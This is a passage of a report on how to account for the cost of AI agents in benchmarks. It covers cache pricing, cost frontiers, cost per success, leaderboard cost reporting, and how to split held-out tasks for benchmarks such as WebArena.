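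Whether a sixfold error is tolerable depends on how much the agents' costs differ. In CRM-Agent-Bench, running all 555 tasks cost $2.14 with GPT-4.1 Nano and $191.00 with Claude Opus 5, an 89-fold difference that a change of accounting convention is unlikely to reverse. Agents whose costs differ by a factor of two or three need more careful accounting. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), a benchmark of agents that serve the same user over a long period, reports dollar totals both with and without the cache discount. About 64% of the agents' input came from the cache. Publishing both totals takes almost no extra work and shows readers how much the cost depends on caching.

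### Turning a dollar budget into tokens

An evaluator who wants to give every model the same dollar budget has to convert it into a number of tokens, because the scaffold needs a limit that it can enforce during the run. Benchek and colleagues use the formula

tokens(B) = B / ((0.9p + 0.1c) / 1,000,000),

where B is the budget in dollars, p is the price of a million input tokens and c is the price of a million output tokens. The formula assumes that 90% of tokens are input and 10% are output. Claude Fable 5 costs $10 and $50, so a million mixed tokens cost 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $50 = $14, and $1 buys about 71,420 tokens. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 costs $1.25 and $4.25, so $1 buys about 645,160.

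With an allowance of $1 per task, Fable met 11.8% of the grading criteria and Muse Spark met 47.2%. With $50, Fable met 55.2% and Muse Spark was within four points of that, but Fable spent an average of $32.36 per run and Muse Spark spent $5.25.

These dollar figures are rough. The formula has no cache discount, so if every resent token counts, the example run above would need a budget of $4.78, although it costs $1.00. The formula may also assume too high a share of output tokens for agents. Output made up less than 1% of Claude Opus 4.7's tokens in NatureBench, though scientific coding may differ from bookkeeping.

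Benchek and colleagues also used the higher price wherever a provider charges more for long requests. For GPT-5.6 Sol they entered $10 for input and $45 for output. According to *Beyond a Better Score* (2026), which tested agents on physics data, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half when a single request to that model exceeds 272,000 input tokens, so the ordinary prices would be $5 and $30. The $1 budget allowed GPT-5.6 Sol only 74,070 tokens, too few for such a long request. At the ordinary prices, $1 would have bought about 133,000 tokens. The low-budget scores therefore understate what GPT-5.6 Sol could do for the money, and the scores of other models with two price levels have the same problem.

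### What the logs leave out

This arithmetic relies on providers' logs, which report input tokens differently. OpenAI reports a total that includes cached input, whereas Anthropic reports uncached input, cache writes and cache reads separately. For the example run, OpenAI's input figure would be 2.2 million tokens. Anthropic's uncached input figure would be close to zero if the scaffold stored all new text in the cache. An evaluator who treated these two figures as equivalent would conclude that one model had processed almost no input. *MExAS* subtracts cached tokens from OpenAI's total, and adds uncached input to cache writes for Anthropic, so that "new input" means the same thing for both.

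Dollar amounts recorded with a run can also be unreliable. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build and improve agents, recalculates costs from token counts because the dollar amounts saved with its runs left out some model calls. When a log lacks the amount of cached input, the benchmark prices all input at the full rate, which can overstate the cost but doesn't omit any of it.

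NatureBench ran several companies' models inside Claude Code, whose logs of output tokens were incomplete for models from companies other than Anthropic. For five of the ten agents in its cost table, it estimates output tokens from the text in the log, at four characters per token, and marks the affected figures with an asterisk. If a model's reasoning doesn't appear in the log, the estimate will be too low. Some charges couldn't be recovered, including fees for cache storage and OpenAI's higher prices for long requests. Logs that only give totals for a run don't show which requests were long enough for the higher prices, so the average of $6.01 for GPT-5.5 may be too low. Saving each call's token counts during the run would solve these problems.

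### Questions asked together or one at a time

Even an accurate cost count can mislead developers if the benchmark doesn't match how their system will be used. NovelQA spreads the cost of reading each novel over 5 to 100 questions. In Kapoor and colleagues' comparison, retrieving relevant passages therefore cost half as much as reading the whole novel on the benchmark, but was over 20 times cheaper when questions were asked one at a time.

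At $1.25 per million tokens, for example, reading a 200,000-token novel costs 25 cents. Reading it once for 50 questions costs half a cent per question, while rereading it for every question costs 25 cents per question, or $12.50 in total. Retrieval sends only a few passages per question, so its cost is about the same either way.

Kapoor and colleagues assumed that the model would process the novel again for each question. Caching would reduce the cost of the 50 separate questions to about $1.48, but only if each question arrives while the provider is still storing the novel. Anthropic's cache lasts five minutes or one hour, so someone who asks one question every evening would pay full price each time. An evaluator therefore needs to know how many real requests there will be and how far apart they are.

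### Dollars, tokens or parameters

Researchers disagree about whether to report costs in dollars, partly because the cost of reaching a given score falls every year. Different providers also charge different amounts for the same model. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* reports tests that used Claude and GPT through Amazon's cloud, at 10% above standard rates. The physics team worked under a subscription, so its list-price total isn't what it paid. A model that an evaluator runs on its own machines has no listed price. Banerjee and colleagues enter "n/a" for three such models, while *AppSci-Bench* uses the prices of Fireworks, a company that hosts open models. Using a hosting company's prices at least allows a comparison, provided that a buyer could get those prices.

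Token counts don't change when prices do, so they are the better measure for comparing two scaffolds around the same model. They work poorly for comparing different models, because each model divides text into tokens in its own way and a large model needs more computing per token than a small one. On the messaging app, with each agent owning one feature, DeepSeek V4 Flash used 474 million tokens for about $3, while Claude Opus 4.8 used 114 million for $654. Benchek and colleagues chose dollar budgets because they account for differences in both tokens and prices.

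Parameter counts are even worse for a buyer. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that Mistral based its chart on active parameters because this measure made its own models look good. If every developer chose a measure that way, nobody could compare their results. Parameter counts also don't reflect how many steps an agent takes, so they are the same whether it retries once or a hundred times.

Because prices change, Kapoor and colleagues propose publishing the numbers of input and output tokens along with the dollar cost. They also built a simple web page where readers can enter current prices and recalculate every cost. The proposal resolves most of the dispute, because researchers can use the token counts and buyers can convert them to dollars at current prices. However, totals for input and output are no longer enough, because cached and new input have such different prices. Budanaz and colleagues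 release separate counts of new input, cached input and output tokens for every task, so that readers can apply their own weights.

Repricing can't correct a run that stopped at a dollar limit. If prices halve, the same limit buys twice as many tokens, and nobody can tell from the old log whether the agent would have solved the task with them. Evaluators who set limits in dollars should therefore publish the token limits as well, and run the test again if prices change a lot.

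### A minimum cost report

The entries below are invented, for a benchmark of 500 tasks on which the average run matches the example above.

| Line | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and scaffold | Exact version of each, with the reasoning setting |
| Prices | $1.25 input, $0.125 cached, $10 output per million tokens; provider's list price on 1 December 2026 |
| Tokens | 100 million new input, 1 billion cached, 25 million output; cache writes at no extra charge; no estimates |
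| Model cost | $500 with cache discount, $1,625 without |
| Tools and computing | $40 for servers |
| Successes and failures | 300 tasks solved, 200 failed; failed runs account for $260 of the model cost |
| Cost per success | $540 / 300 = $1.80 |
| Lost to outages | 6 runs, repeated; $4, not in the total |
| Tuning | $90, once, not in the total |
| Left out | Simulated user and final grader |
| Limits and pattern of use | 5 million tokens per run, shown to the agent; tasks sent one at a time |

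A file with the token counts for every call should accompany the table. The exact model version matters because two versions can have very different prices. In April 2024, OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and $10 for the newest version.

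## Comparing agents at equal cost

An evaluator who knows each agent's cost and accuracy can draw a cost frontier, which consists of the agents and mixtures of agents that no other option beats on accuracy at the same or lower cost. Economists call this a Pareto frontier. Four agents from Kapoor and colleagues' HumanEval experiment are enough to build one, using each agent's cost for all 164 problems.

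| Agent | Accuracy | Cost | Price of each extra problem solved, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one try | 73.9% | $0.05 | |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 | 1 cent |
| GPT-4, one try | 89.6% | $1.93 | 22 cents |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 | 9 cents |

Each agent costs more than the one above it and solves more problems, so none is better than another on both measures. But the cost of each additional problem solved rises to 22 cents for the step up to GPT-4, then falls to 9 cents for the step up to warming. Anyone willing to pay the 22 cents would therefore do better to choose warming over GPT-4.

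A developer who can't afford warming on every problem can use it on some of them. If the developer uses warming on a random 76% of the problems and escalation on the rest, the expected cost is 0.76 × $2.45 + 0.24 × $0.27 = $1.93, and the expected accuracy is 0.76 × 93.2% + 0.24 × 85.0% = 91.2%. GPT-4 alone costs the same and scores 89.6%, so it falls below the frontier.

On a chart of accuracy against cost, the mixtures of two agents lie on the straight line between them. To draw the frontier, an evaluator discards every agent that another one matches or beats for less money, and then every agent that lies below a line joining two others. The remaining line is steep at first and then flattens, because each extra solved problem costs more than the last. Here it runs from GPT-3.5 through escalation to warming, and each extra solved problem between escalation and warming costs 16 cents.

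The line technically continues to LDB with GPT-4, which scored 93.3% for $6.36. That is 0.1 points more than warming for an extra $3.91, or about $24 per additional problem solved. But the difference is only a sixth of one problem, far too small for five runs to establish. The case against GPT-4 alone is also weaker than it looks, because the mixture's lead of 1.6 points is fewer than three problems. If warming and escalation had each scored the lowest of their five results, the mixture would have scored 90.2%, which is within GPT-4's range.

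### When mixing is realistic

Random mixing suits someone with many separate tasks who cares about the total number solved, such as a company with thousands of bugs to fix. It is less useful for someone with one task and a fixed budget, who must pay the full price of whichever agent the draw selects. Running two agents also takes more upkeep than running one. Whether a mixture would be better value doesn't matter to a researcher who wants to know how good GPT-4 is.

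Where mixing is possible, a developer can often do better than choosing at random. Escalation, for example, mixes models by using an expensive one only on problems where cheaper ones failed the example tests. A sensible mixture can therefore do at least as well as the straight line.

Some frontiers, such as those in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, also include the option of using no agent, which scores 0% for $0. Suppose one agent costs $1 per task and solves 20% of tasks, while another costs $3 and solves 75%. Using the $3 agent on a third of the tasks and skipping the rest solves 25% of all tasks at an average cost of $1 per task, so the $1 agent drops off the frontier. Skipping tasks is practical for someone searching thousands of programs for security holes, but not for someone who must repair every bug on a list.

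### Cost per success

The same two agents can be compared with a single number. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the cost per success on a problem as

v = C / R,

where C is the expected cost of one try and R is its chance of success. The $1 agent costs $1 / 0.20 = $5 per success and the $3 agent costs $3 / 0.75 = $4.

The formula assumes that tries are independent. If the $1 agent always solves the same 20% of tasks, it still costs $5 per success over a large batch, but retrying won't solve the other 80%.

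It also assumes that the user can recognise a right answer reliably and for free. In the earlier comparison, a $0.10 try that works 20% of the time was a better buy than a $1 try that works 80% of the time. If a person has to check every answer, the cheaper try loses that advantage once a check costs more than $0.20. At $1 per check, a success costs $5.50 with the cheaper try and $2.50 with the other. The basic formula also leaves out the damage done by wrong answers, though Erol and colleagues suggest adding the costs of checking and of wrong answers to C.

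Erol and colleagues tested whether a majority vote among three or four answers would lower the cost per success on six sets of questions, ranging from two-digit addition to competition mathematics. It didn't on any of them. Voting can't lower the cost per success when every vote costs the same. Three votes cost three times as much as one, and the winning answer can be right only if at least one of the three is, which is at most three times as likely as a single answer being right. The result is therefore not evidence against voting for someone who can't check answers and needs the first one submitted to be right. Having a model revise its own answer cut the cost by 25% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but had no benefit on four of the other five sets.

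Ranking agents by cost per success alone can reward useless ones. A model that guesses at random on questions with four options is right a quarter of the time and costs almost nothing. When Erol and colleagues told the small model Llama-3.1-8B to guess on GPQA Diamond, its cost per success was about $0.0002, against $8.07 for the best of the models that tried to answer. A leaderboard that uses this measure should therefore also set a minimum accuracy.

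A model's cost per success is infinite on any problem it never solves, so its average over the benchmark would be infinite too. Erol and colleagues avoid this by assigning each problem to a human expert if the expert would be cheaper than the model. By this method, solving a problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, costs an average of $14.01 with GPT-4o available and $2.03 with o3-mini. Evaluators who do not know what an expert would cost can instead divide total spending by total successes.

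### Four other ways to compare agents

An agent's score usually depends on how much it is allowed to spend, so each agent appears as a curve on a chart of score against cost. The scores below are invented to show how the choice of measure can change which agent ranks first.

| Spending per task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 15% |
| $10 | 50% | 50% |
| $100 | 52% | 70% |

The usual measure is the score at a fixed budget. If one agent scores higher at $1 and another scores higher at $100, whoever sets the budget can decide the ranking. Contests often fix the budget. According to its *Leaderboard*, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that publishes puzzle benchmarks, allowed contest entries $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or about $0.42 per task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% at $0.20 per task.

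An evaluator can instead raise the budget until the score stops improving and report that score, which comes closer to measuring the capability ceiling. Agent A levels off at about 52%, but Agent B is still improving at $100, so it has no plateau to report.

The reverse comparison is spending at a fixed score, which is how much an agent must spend to reach a target. It is useful for tracking how quickly a given level of performance gets cheaper. Agent A needs $1 to reach a target of 40%, while Agent B needs more. If the target is 60%, Agent A may never reach it, however much is spent.

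The last measure is value net of cost. If a success is worth $20, Agent A does best by spending $1 per task, for an expected gain of 0.40 × $20 − $1 = $7, and Agent B can gain at most $2. If a success is worth $1,000, Agent A gains at most $490, by spending $10, and Agent B gains $600 by spending $100. This is the best measure for a buyer who can put a price on success. A public leaderboard can't set one price on success for all its readers, so it should publish scores at several budgets and let readers calculate the net value themselves. Other measures also compare agents with humans. One is the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an agent still matches a person who has the same money to spend.

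### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to draw cost frontiers for many benchmarks with the same software. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, which took 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000. The software connects to any agent through a small standard interface, spreads the runs over hundreds of virtual machines, and records every model call with its tokens and cost.

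The most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on a benchmark's frontier. Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared on seven frontiers, more than any other model, while GPT-5 and the low-reasoning setting of o4-mini appeared on four each. An agent can be at the cheap end of a frontier with quite a low score, so these seven appearances don't show that Gemini 2.0 Flash solved the most tasks. It cost $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for Claude Opus 4.1.

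Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings of four models across the benchmarks, and the higher setting had equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Their abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 include ties. If extra reasoning made no difference, about half the comparisons or slightly more would come out this way, so the result is evidence of little benefit rather than of harm. The "high" setting for the Claude models was only 4,096 tokens, so their results can't show what much longer reasoning would do.

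Two agents with similar accuracy on Online Mind2Web differed ninefold in cost. The cheaper agent was GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold, and the other was Claude Sonnet 4 in the BrowserUse scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues present the gap as an effect of scaffolds, but the models differed as well. They also found that Claude models did better in BrowserUse and OpenAI models did better in SeeAct, so testing every model in one scaffold would have favoured one company's models.

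General-purpose scaffolds tended to be cheaper but less accurate than specialised ones. Kapoor and colleagues compared a general-purpose scaffold with benchmark-specific scaffolds on three benchmarks. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons, but the specialised one was more accurate in 11 of 12 runs on a small version of SWE-bench Verified and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents must reproduce the results of published papers.

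A frontier drawn in tokens can include different models from one drawn in dollars. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier in three of the eight benchmarks it ran on, but on the dollar frontier in only one, because its tokens were expensive. A price cut can change which models are on the dollar frontier, even if the models themselves stay the same. OpenAI, for example, has cut the price of o3 by 80% since its release.

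A frontier also covers only the agents that someone has tested. According to Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard website, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, did far better on CORE-Bench in a scaffold based on Claude Code than in the specialised scaffold the project had used. After corrections to the grading, the improvement was large enough for the team to declare the benchmark solved. The team has since paused adding new models to the leaderboard, so its frontiers are now mainly useful as evidence about method.

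### How many steps on the frontier are real?

Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, reanalyzed the leaderboard's logs and tested each gain in accuracy from one run on a cost-accuracy frontier to the next more expensive one. Across seven benchmarks, 27 of 35 gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

Their test uses only the tasks that exactly one of the two agents solved. If there are six such tasks and the same agent solved all six, the probability of a split that lopsided by chance is 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3%, which is below the usual 5% threshold. With five tasks, the probability is about 6%, which is too high. The smallest gap the test can detect on n tasks is therefore 6/n, or 12.5 percentage points for the 48 SWE-bench tasks in their data.

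Larger gaps can also fall short of statistical significance, because each agent usually solves some tasks that the other doesn't and because comparing many pairs requires a stricter threshold. On those 48 tasks, the top run cost $170.78 and solved seven more than a run that cost $34.16, but this 14.6-point gap was not statistically significant.

The best estimate is still that the top agent solves seven more tasks for an extra $136.62, or about $20 each. A company that values a repair at several hundred dollars should probably pay for the top agent, or at least test both on more tasks, rather than assume they are equally good and buy the cheaper one. Srinivasan and Menzies make a similar point with their own data, in which they could show that two runs were within 10 points of each other for only 4.8% of the pairs on SWE-bench.

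Errors in cost can put an agent in the wrong place on the chart's cost axis. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated the leaderboard's costs from token logs at standard prices. The typical published figure was right, but one SWE-bench run listed at $489.29 came to $41.76, apparently because the logs had counted cached tokens twice. Another 16 runs used o3's price from before it was cut, so their listed costs were five times what they would be at the new price.

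### Tuning for accuracy and cost together

Developers usually tune an agent for accuracy alone. Kapoor and colleagues tuned their Wikipedia-search agent for both accuracy and cost on HotPotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one article. They counted an answer as correct if the agent found all the articles it needed.

Kapoor and colleagues started with DSPy, a tool that chooses worked examples to include in an agent's prompt. It normally includes up to eight, and the user pays for those tokens on every question. They instead searched over the number and choice of examples, the temperature, and whether to include formatting instructions. They tuned on 100 questions and tested on 200 others. Costs are per 100 questions and exclude the one-time cost of tuning.

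| Method | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting instructions, no tuning | 37.7%, $0.07 | 52.7%, $0.11 |
| DSPy, simple selection | 47.0%, $0.38 | 62.2%, $0.66 |
| DSPy, random search | 49.5%, $0.38 | 61.7%, $0.64 |
| Joint tuning | 50.9%, $0.17 | 60.1%, $0.37 |

Joint tuning cut the cost per question by 53% for GPT-3.5 and 41% for Llama-3-70B. Kapoor and colleagues describe the accuracy as similar, though the Llama agent lost about two points. Compared with simple selection, the search pays for itself after about 1,300 questions with Llama-3-70B and a similar number with GPT-3.5. Compared with DSPy's random search, which is also expensive to run, it pays for itself after about nine questions with GPT-3.5 and immediately with Llama-3-70B.

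In the same table, Llama-3-70B with only formatting instructions scored slightly higher than the tuned GPT-3.5 agent and cost about a third less, so developers should compare models before paying to tune one. The study is a small demonstration, and its error bars come from rerunning the finished agents, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if someone repeated the tuning.

### How leaderboards show cost now

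ARC Prize plots score against cost per task, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* joins the points for one model at different reasoning levels with a line. ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games whose rules the agent must work out by playing. The leaderboard's notes tell readers to expect a score that levels off as reasoning increases. The results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 were stranger than that, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports (costs are to the nearest $100):

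| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

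In the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Each of the six Provider Adapter runs cost less and was more accurate than any of the six standard runs. Maximum effort was the cheapest setting in both scaffolds, probably because an agent that thinks harder about each move wastes fewer of them. In the standard scaffold, maximum effort also produced the highest score.

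ARC Prize reports scores from both scaffolds, because the standard one compares models under the same conditions and the other measures what a model can do with its maker's own tools. Readers can easily confuse the two kinds of score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, because the scores came from different scaffolds.

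Scaffolds don't always matter this much. imec's *Does your harness* compared three coding scaffolds on 64 tasks. Each solved 32 or 33 tasks with the model GLM-5.3-Flash and between 28 and 33 with Qwen3.8-27B. They differed more clearly in how many tokens they used.

ARC Prize calculates costs from retail token prices. It runs each setting only once, so the gap between 98.6% and 99.9% may be luck. Its testing policy limits each run to $10,000. According to the leaderboard's notes, it shows only systems below that amount, but all twelve Astra runs cost more. The limit therefore isn't a common budget, and comparing entries at equal cost requires checking what each one cost.

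Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, plots its Coding Agent Index against the average cost per task and draws a Pareto line through the chart. Its *Coding Agent Benchmarks* has separate charts for tokens and running time. The index averages three benchmarks with 322 tasks in total, and each agent attempts every task three times. Each entry is a combination of model, scaffold and settings, so the same model can appear several times.

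According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, Artificial Analysis has since November 2026 calculated most costs from each run's token counts and the model's typical cache rate, which it measures separately. This makes the figure a better guide to what an ordinary user would pay, because caching during a test can be unusually good or bad. However, a typical rate for the model may hide differences between scaffolds. A scaffold that keeps changing the start of its prompt, and so benefits little from caching, could look cheaper than it is. The figures also exclude servers, engineering and human supervision, and many users pay for a subscription rather than by the token.

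Arena (2026) draws a frontier from people's real sessions with agents instead of a fixed set of tasks. In August 2026 it listed these models, among others, as Pareto optimal:

| Model and reasoning setting | Net improvement | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, high | 12.19% | $1.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 10.86% | $1.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high | 9.78% | $1.11 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 8.90% | $0.97 |
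| GPT-5.5, high | 7.73% | $0.74 |

Arena's list evidently doesn't take mixtures of models into account. Sending 62% of tasks to Claude Opus 4.8 and the rest to GPT-5.5 on its high setting would also cost $0.97 per task and give an average improvement of about 9.0%. GPT-5.5 on its extra-high setting therefore falls just below the frontier, as GPT-4 did on HumanEval, but the difference of 0.1 points is too small to matter to a buyer.

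## Choosing which tasks to hold out

A cost frontier compares agents only on the benchmark's own tasks. An agent that ranks high because its developers knew those tasks may do no better than its rivals on a buyer's work. Held-out tasks guard against this. Kapoor and colleagues propose that the broader the ability a benchmark is meant to measure, the more its held-out tasks should differ from the visible ones.

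### Four levels of generality

The narrowest benchmarks cover one kind of task, such as US grade-school maths problems, under fixed conditions. Their held-out sets only need new problems of the same kind, so a developer can write one large set of problems and hold back a random part of it.

Airlines redesign their websites, so a benchmark for agents that book flights should hold out redesigned websites as well as new bookings. *TimeWarp* (2026) pairs each of its 231 web-browsing goals with six versions of the websites involved, which makes 1,386 tasks. An evaluator can therefore let developers tune their agents on some versions, then test the agents on the others with the same goals.

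A claim about an agent's ability in a whole field, such as using the web, needs to be tested on kinds of task that developers haven't seen. *Mind2Web* (2023) has three test sets that are increasingly different from its 1,009 training tasks. One has 252 new tasks on familiar websites, another has 177 tasks on new websites of familiar types, and the last has 912 tasks from two types of website, information and services, that are absent from the training set. Separate scores for the three sets show how well an agent handles tasks that are less and less like those it was trained on.

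The broadest claim about an agent is that it can work in any field, for example by both browsing the web and controlling a robot. A benchmark that tests this claim would have to hold out whole fields. Kapoor and colleagues aren't sure that anyone needs such a benchmark, since evaluators could combine scores from several narrower benchmarks.

Researchers use terms like "domain" and "out of distribution" for very different gaps between training and test tasks, so readers need to know what changed before drawing conclusions from these labels. Mind2Web calls each broad type of website a domain, while Kapoor and colleagues treat the whole web as one. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trains an agent on WebArena and labels two other benchmarks as out of distribution. VisualWebArena extends WebArena with different tasks, some of them on shopping and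 Reddit sites, while MiniWoB uses an entirely different environment.

### The survey of 17 benchmarks

Kapoor and colleagues applied their rule to 17 agent benchmarks in 2024:

| What the benchmark claims to measure | What it should hold out | Benchmarks with adequate holdouts |
|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions | New samples | 1 of 1 |
| One task under changing conditions | Samples under changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
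| Any task in one field | New kinds of task | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in any field | New fields | 0 of 2 |

Five of the 17 passed. Another five had held-out tasks that were too similar to the visible ones, and seven had no held-out tasks and no stated plan to create any. The counting rule was generous, because a benchmark could pass if its developers said they intended to build a suitable holdout. Two of the seven, MINT and τ-bench, planned to add new tasks, but the survey evidently didn't count this as a plan to hold them out. If it had, the third row would be 3 of 8.

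The verdicts also depend on what each benchmark is meant to measure, which was often unclear, so Kapoor and colleagues had to guess. ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks, holds out new rooms and new task instances, but the held-out tasks are of the same six types as the training tasks. It failed as a test of household work in general, though it would have passed as a test of those six types. A benchmark developer who can't build a broader holdout can therefore fix the problem by narrowing the stated scope of the benchmark.

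### WebArena and STeP

WebArena is one of the seven benchmarks with no holdout. Anyone building an agent for it can study all 812 tasks and the copies of six websites they run on. The benchmark should hold out altered versions of those websites if it is meant to measure a fixed set of web tasks, or new sites and new kinds of task if it is meant to measure web use in general.

The agent STeP led the WebArena leaderboard in 2024 with a success rate of 35.8%. To build it, Sodhi, Branavan and colleagues (*SteP*, 2023) grouped WebArena's task types by the procedure needed and wrote 14 "policies", each a prompt with instructions and examples for one procedure. The policies covered at least 50 of the 170 task types the researchers counted. *SteP* reports a success rate of 33.5% on 804 of the tasks, compared with 14.9% for the best earlier agent. On WebArena's copy of Reddit, where the policies covered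 a larger share of the task types, success rose from 11% to 59%.

STeP's exact score is doubtful. Kapoor and colleagues found failed runs recorded as successes in STeP's logs, and they saw no clear reason for leaving out eight tasks. However, the benchmark's copy of Reddit limits how often a user can post, which affected 30 of that site's 129 tasks and may have lowered the score.

The larger problem is that the policies rely on details of these particular websites, such as the "/user/" addresses of Reddit profiles. If the site changed these to "/u/", the agent would request a page that no longer existed, while a person could still click on the name.

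Small risks of this kind add up over a long task. If a step works 98% of the time, the probability that it works 30 times in a row is 0.98^30, or about 55%. Raising the reliability of each step to 99.9% would bring this to 97%. The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the agent can't recover from them. A changed address is worse in one respect, because the policy then fails every time, and so does every task that depends on it.

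Sodhi and colleagues deliberately built STeP for known tasks, as a company automating its own systems would. They list the hand-written policies as a limitation and state that each new field would need its own. They also tested STeP on 45 simple tasks from the MiniWoB++ benchmark, where it succeeded 96% of the time with worked examples from only six of the tasks, so the method transfers to some tasks it has no examples for.

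The STeP paper's main comparison is fair too. An agent with the instructions and examples in one long prompt scored 23% on WebArena, and STeP scored 33%. Both agents had knowledge of the tasks, so the difference is evidence that separate policies help, although the long prompt's 8,000-token limit may have excluded some of the instructions. The leaderboard, however, ranked STeP against agents built without this knowledge. Kapoor and colleagues expect its accuracy to be drastically lower on unfamiliar websites, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

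### Three ways to split WebArena

A developer who wanted to give WebArena a held-out set could split its tasks in at least three ways:

| Split | What the visible and held-out tasks still share | What a held-out score can support |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Websites, task types and often most of the solution | Success on more tasks of the same types |
| By template | Websites, and procedures that several templates need | Success on new tasks on known websites |
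| By website | General web skills, and features common to similar sites | Success on unfamiliar websites |

A template is a task with blanks in it, such as "create a {{site1}} account identical to my {{site2}} one". Published counts of WebArena's templates differ. *WebArena* (2023) gives 241, but its test of human performance used one task from each of "the 170 templates". Sodhi and colleagues also give 170, but the counts for individual websites in their results add up to 180. *Learning to Contextualize Web Pages for Enhanced Decision Making by LLM Agents* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives 190. The average template therefore has between 3.4 and 4.8 tasks. When splitting the benchmark, it is safer to group the tasks directly from the task file than to rely on a published count.

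If a developer holds out a random 20% of tasks and each template has four, more than 99% of held-out tasks will share a template with a task that isn't held out. The chance that the other three tasks from a template are all held out too is 0.2^3, or 0.8%. Real splits come close to this. *MAG* (Gan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) divided 581 WebArena tasks into 407 for training and 174 for testing, and 159 of the test tasks shared a template with a training task. The trained model solved 13.8% of those 159 and one of the other 15 (6.7%), but 15 tasks are too few for a firm conclusion.

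Some researchers deliberately keep the same types of task in the held-out set and the rest. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) tests agents that share a memory of earlier work. It uses 88 WebArena tasks for testing, chosen to preserve the mix of task types, and the other 724 to fill the memory. This is a sensible way to test whether memory helps with recurring types of task, but it can't show that memory helps with new types.

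Seeing one task from a template doesn't always reveal how to solve a held-out task from the same template. "Fork metaseq" and "Fork all repos from Facebook" share a template, but the first requires an agent to copy one software project, while the second requires it to do so many times. GPT-4 solved every task in only four of the 61 templates examined in *WebArena*.

The benefit from siblings probably depends on what an agent learns from them. Lee and colleagues trained a model to rewrite web pages so that agents can follow them more easily. Of their 165 test tasks, 117 were of types seen in training and 48 were not, and the method raised GPT-4o's success rate by about 6% on both groups. A skill such as reading pages may carry over to new types of task even when a stored procedure would not. But 6% of 48 tasks is only about three tasks, so the result doesn't rule out a sizeable advantage for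 familiar types.

**By template.** The developer can instead put all tasks from the same template on the same side of the split. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) does this within each website of VisualWebArena. Knowledge of the websites still leaks, since STeP's "/user/" shortcut would work for any new task involving a Reddit profile.

Some templates also share a procedure, so holding one out doesn't guarantee that its procedure is new to the agent. One STeP policy, for searching orders, covers six task types and 30 tasks. A similar problem can arise in WorkArena, a benchmark of office software. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) trains on 24 WorkArena tasks and tests on seven others, and it reports results on new variations of the training tasks separately. But its training list counts ordering an iPad mini and ordering an iPad Pro as two tasks. If a split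 put one in the training set and the other in the test set, the agent would be tested on a procedure it had already practiced. Grouping templates by procedure before splitting them, much as Sodhi and colleagues did to write their policies, would prevent this.

Agents that learn during the test also need to be tested on tasks that don't share a template, so that they can't reuse one task's solution on another. *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) describes an agent that saves routines from earlier successes and reuses them. WebArena tasks from the same template often have similar solutions, so the paper also tests the agent on a subset with one randomly chosen task per template.

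**By website.** *Learn-by-interact* (2025) generates practice data for agents and tests how well that data carries over to a new website. It holds out WebArena's content management site, which is used to run an online shop, and keeps the amount of data the same whether or not that site is included.

| Data provided | Codestral-22B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 26.0% |
| Other websites only | 12.6% | 28.3% |
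| All websites, including the test site | 17.6% | 29.2% |

Codestral was trained on the data and gained 14.3 points when the data included the test site. The gain was about a third smaller when the data excluded that site. Claude received the data as examples in its prompt and gained much less in both cases. An evaluator who tested Codestral only on websites in its training data would have overestimated its improvement on new ones.

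Even this split leaves some overlap. WebArena's shop and its content management site both deal with orders, products and reviews. Holding out WebArena's copy of GitLab tests what the scaffold and the extra training add on a site that wasn't used to develop them, but the underlying model may already know the real GitLab.

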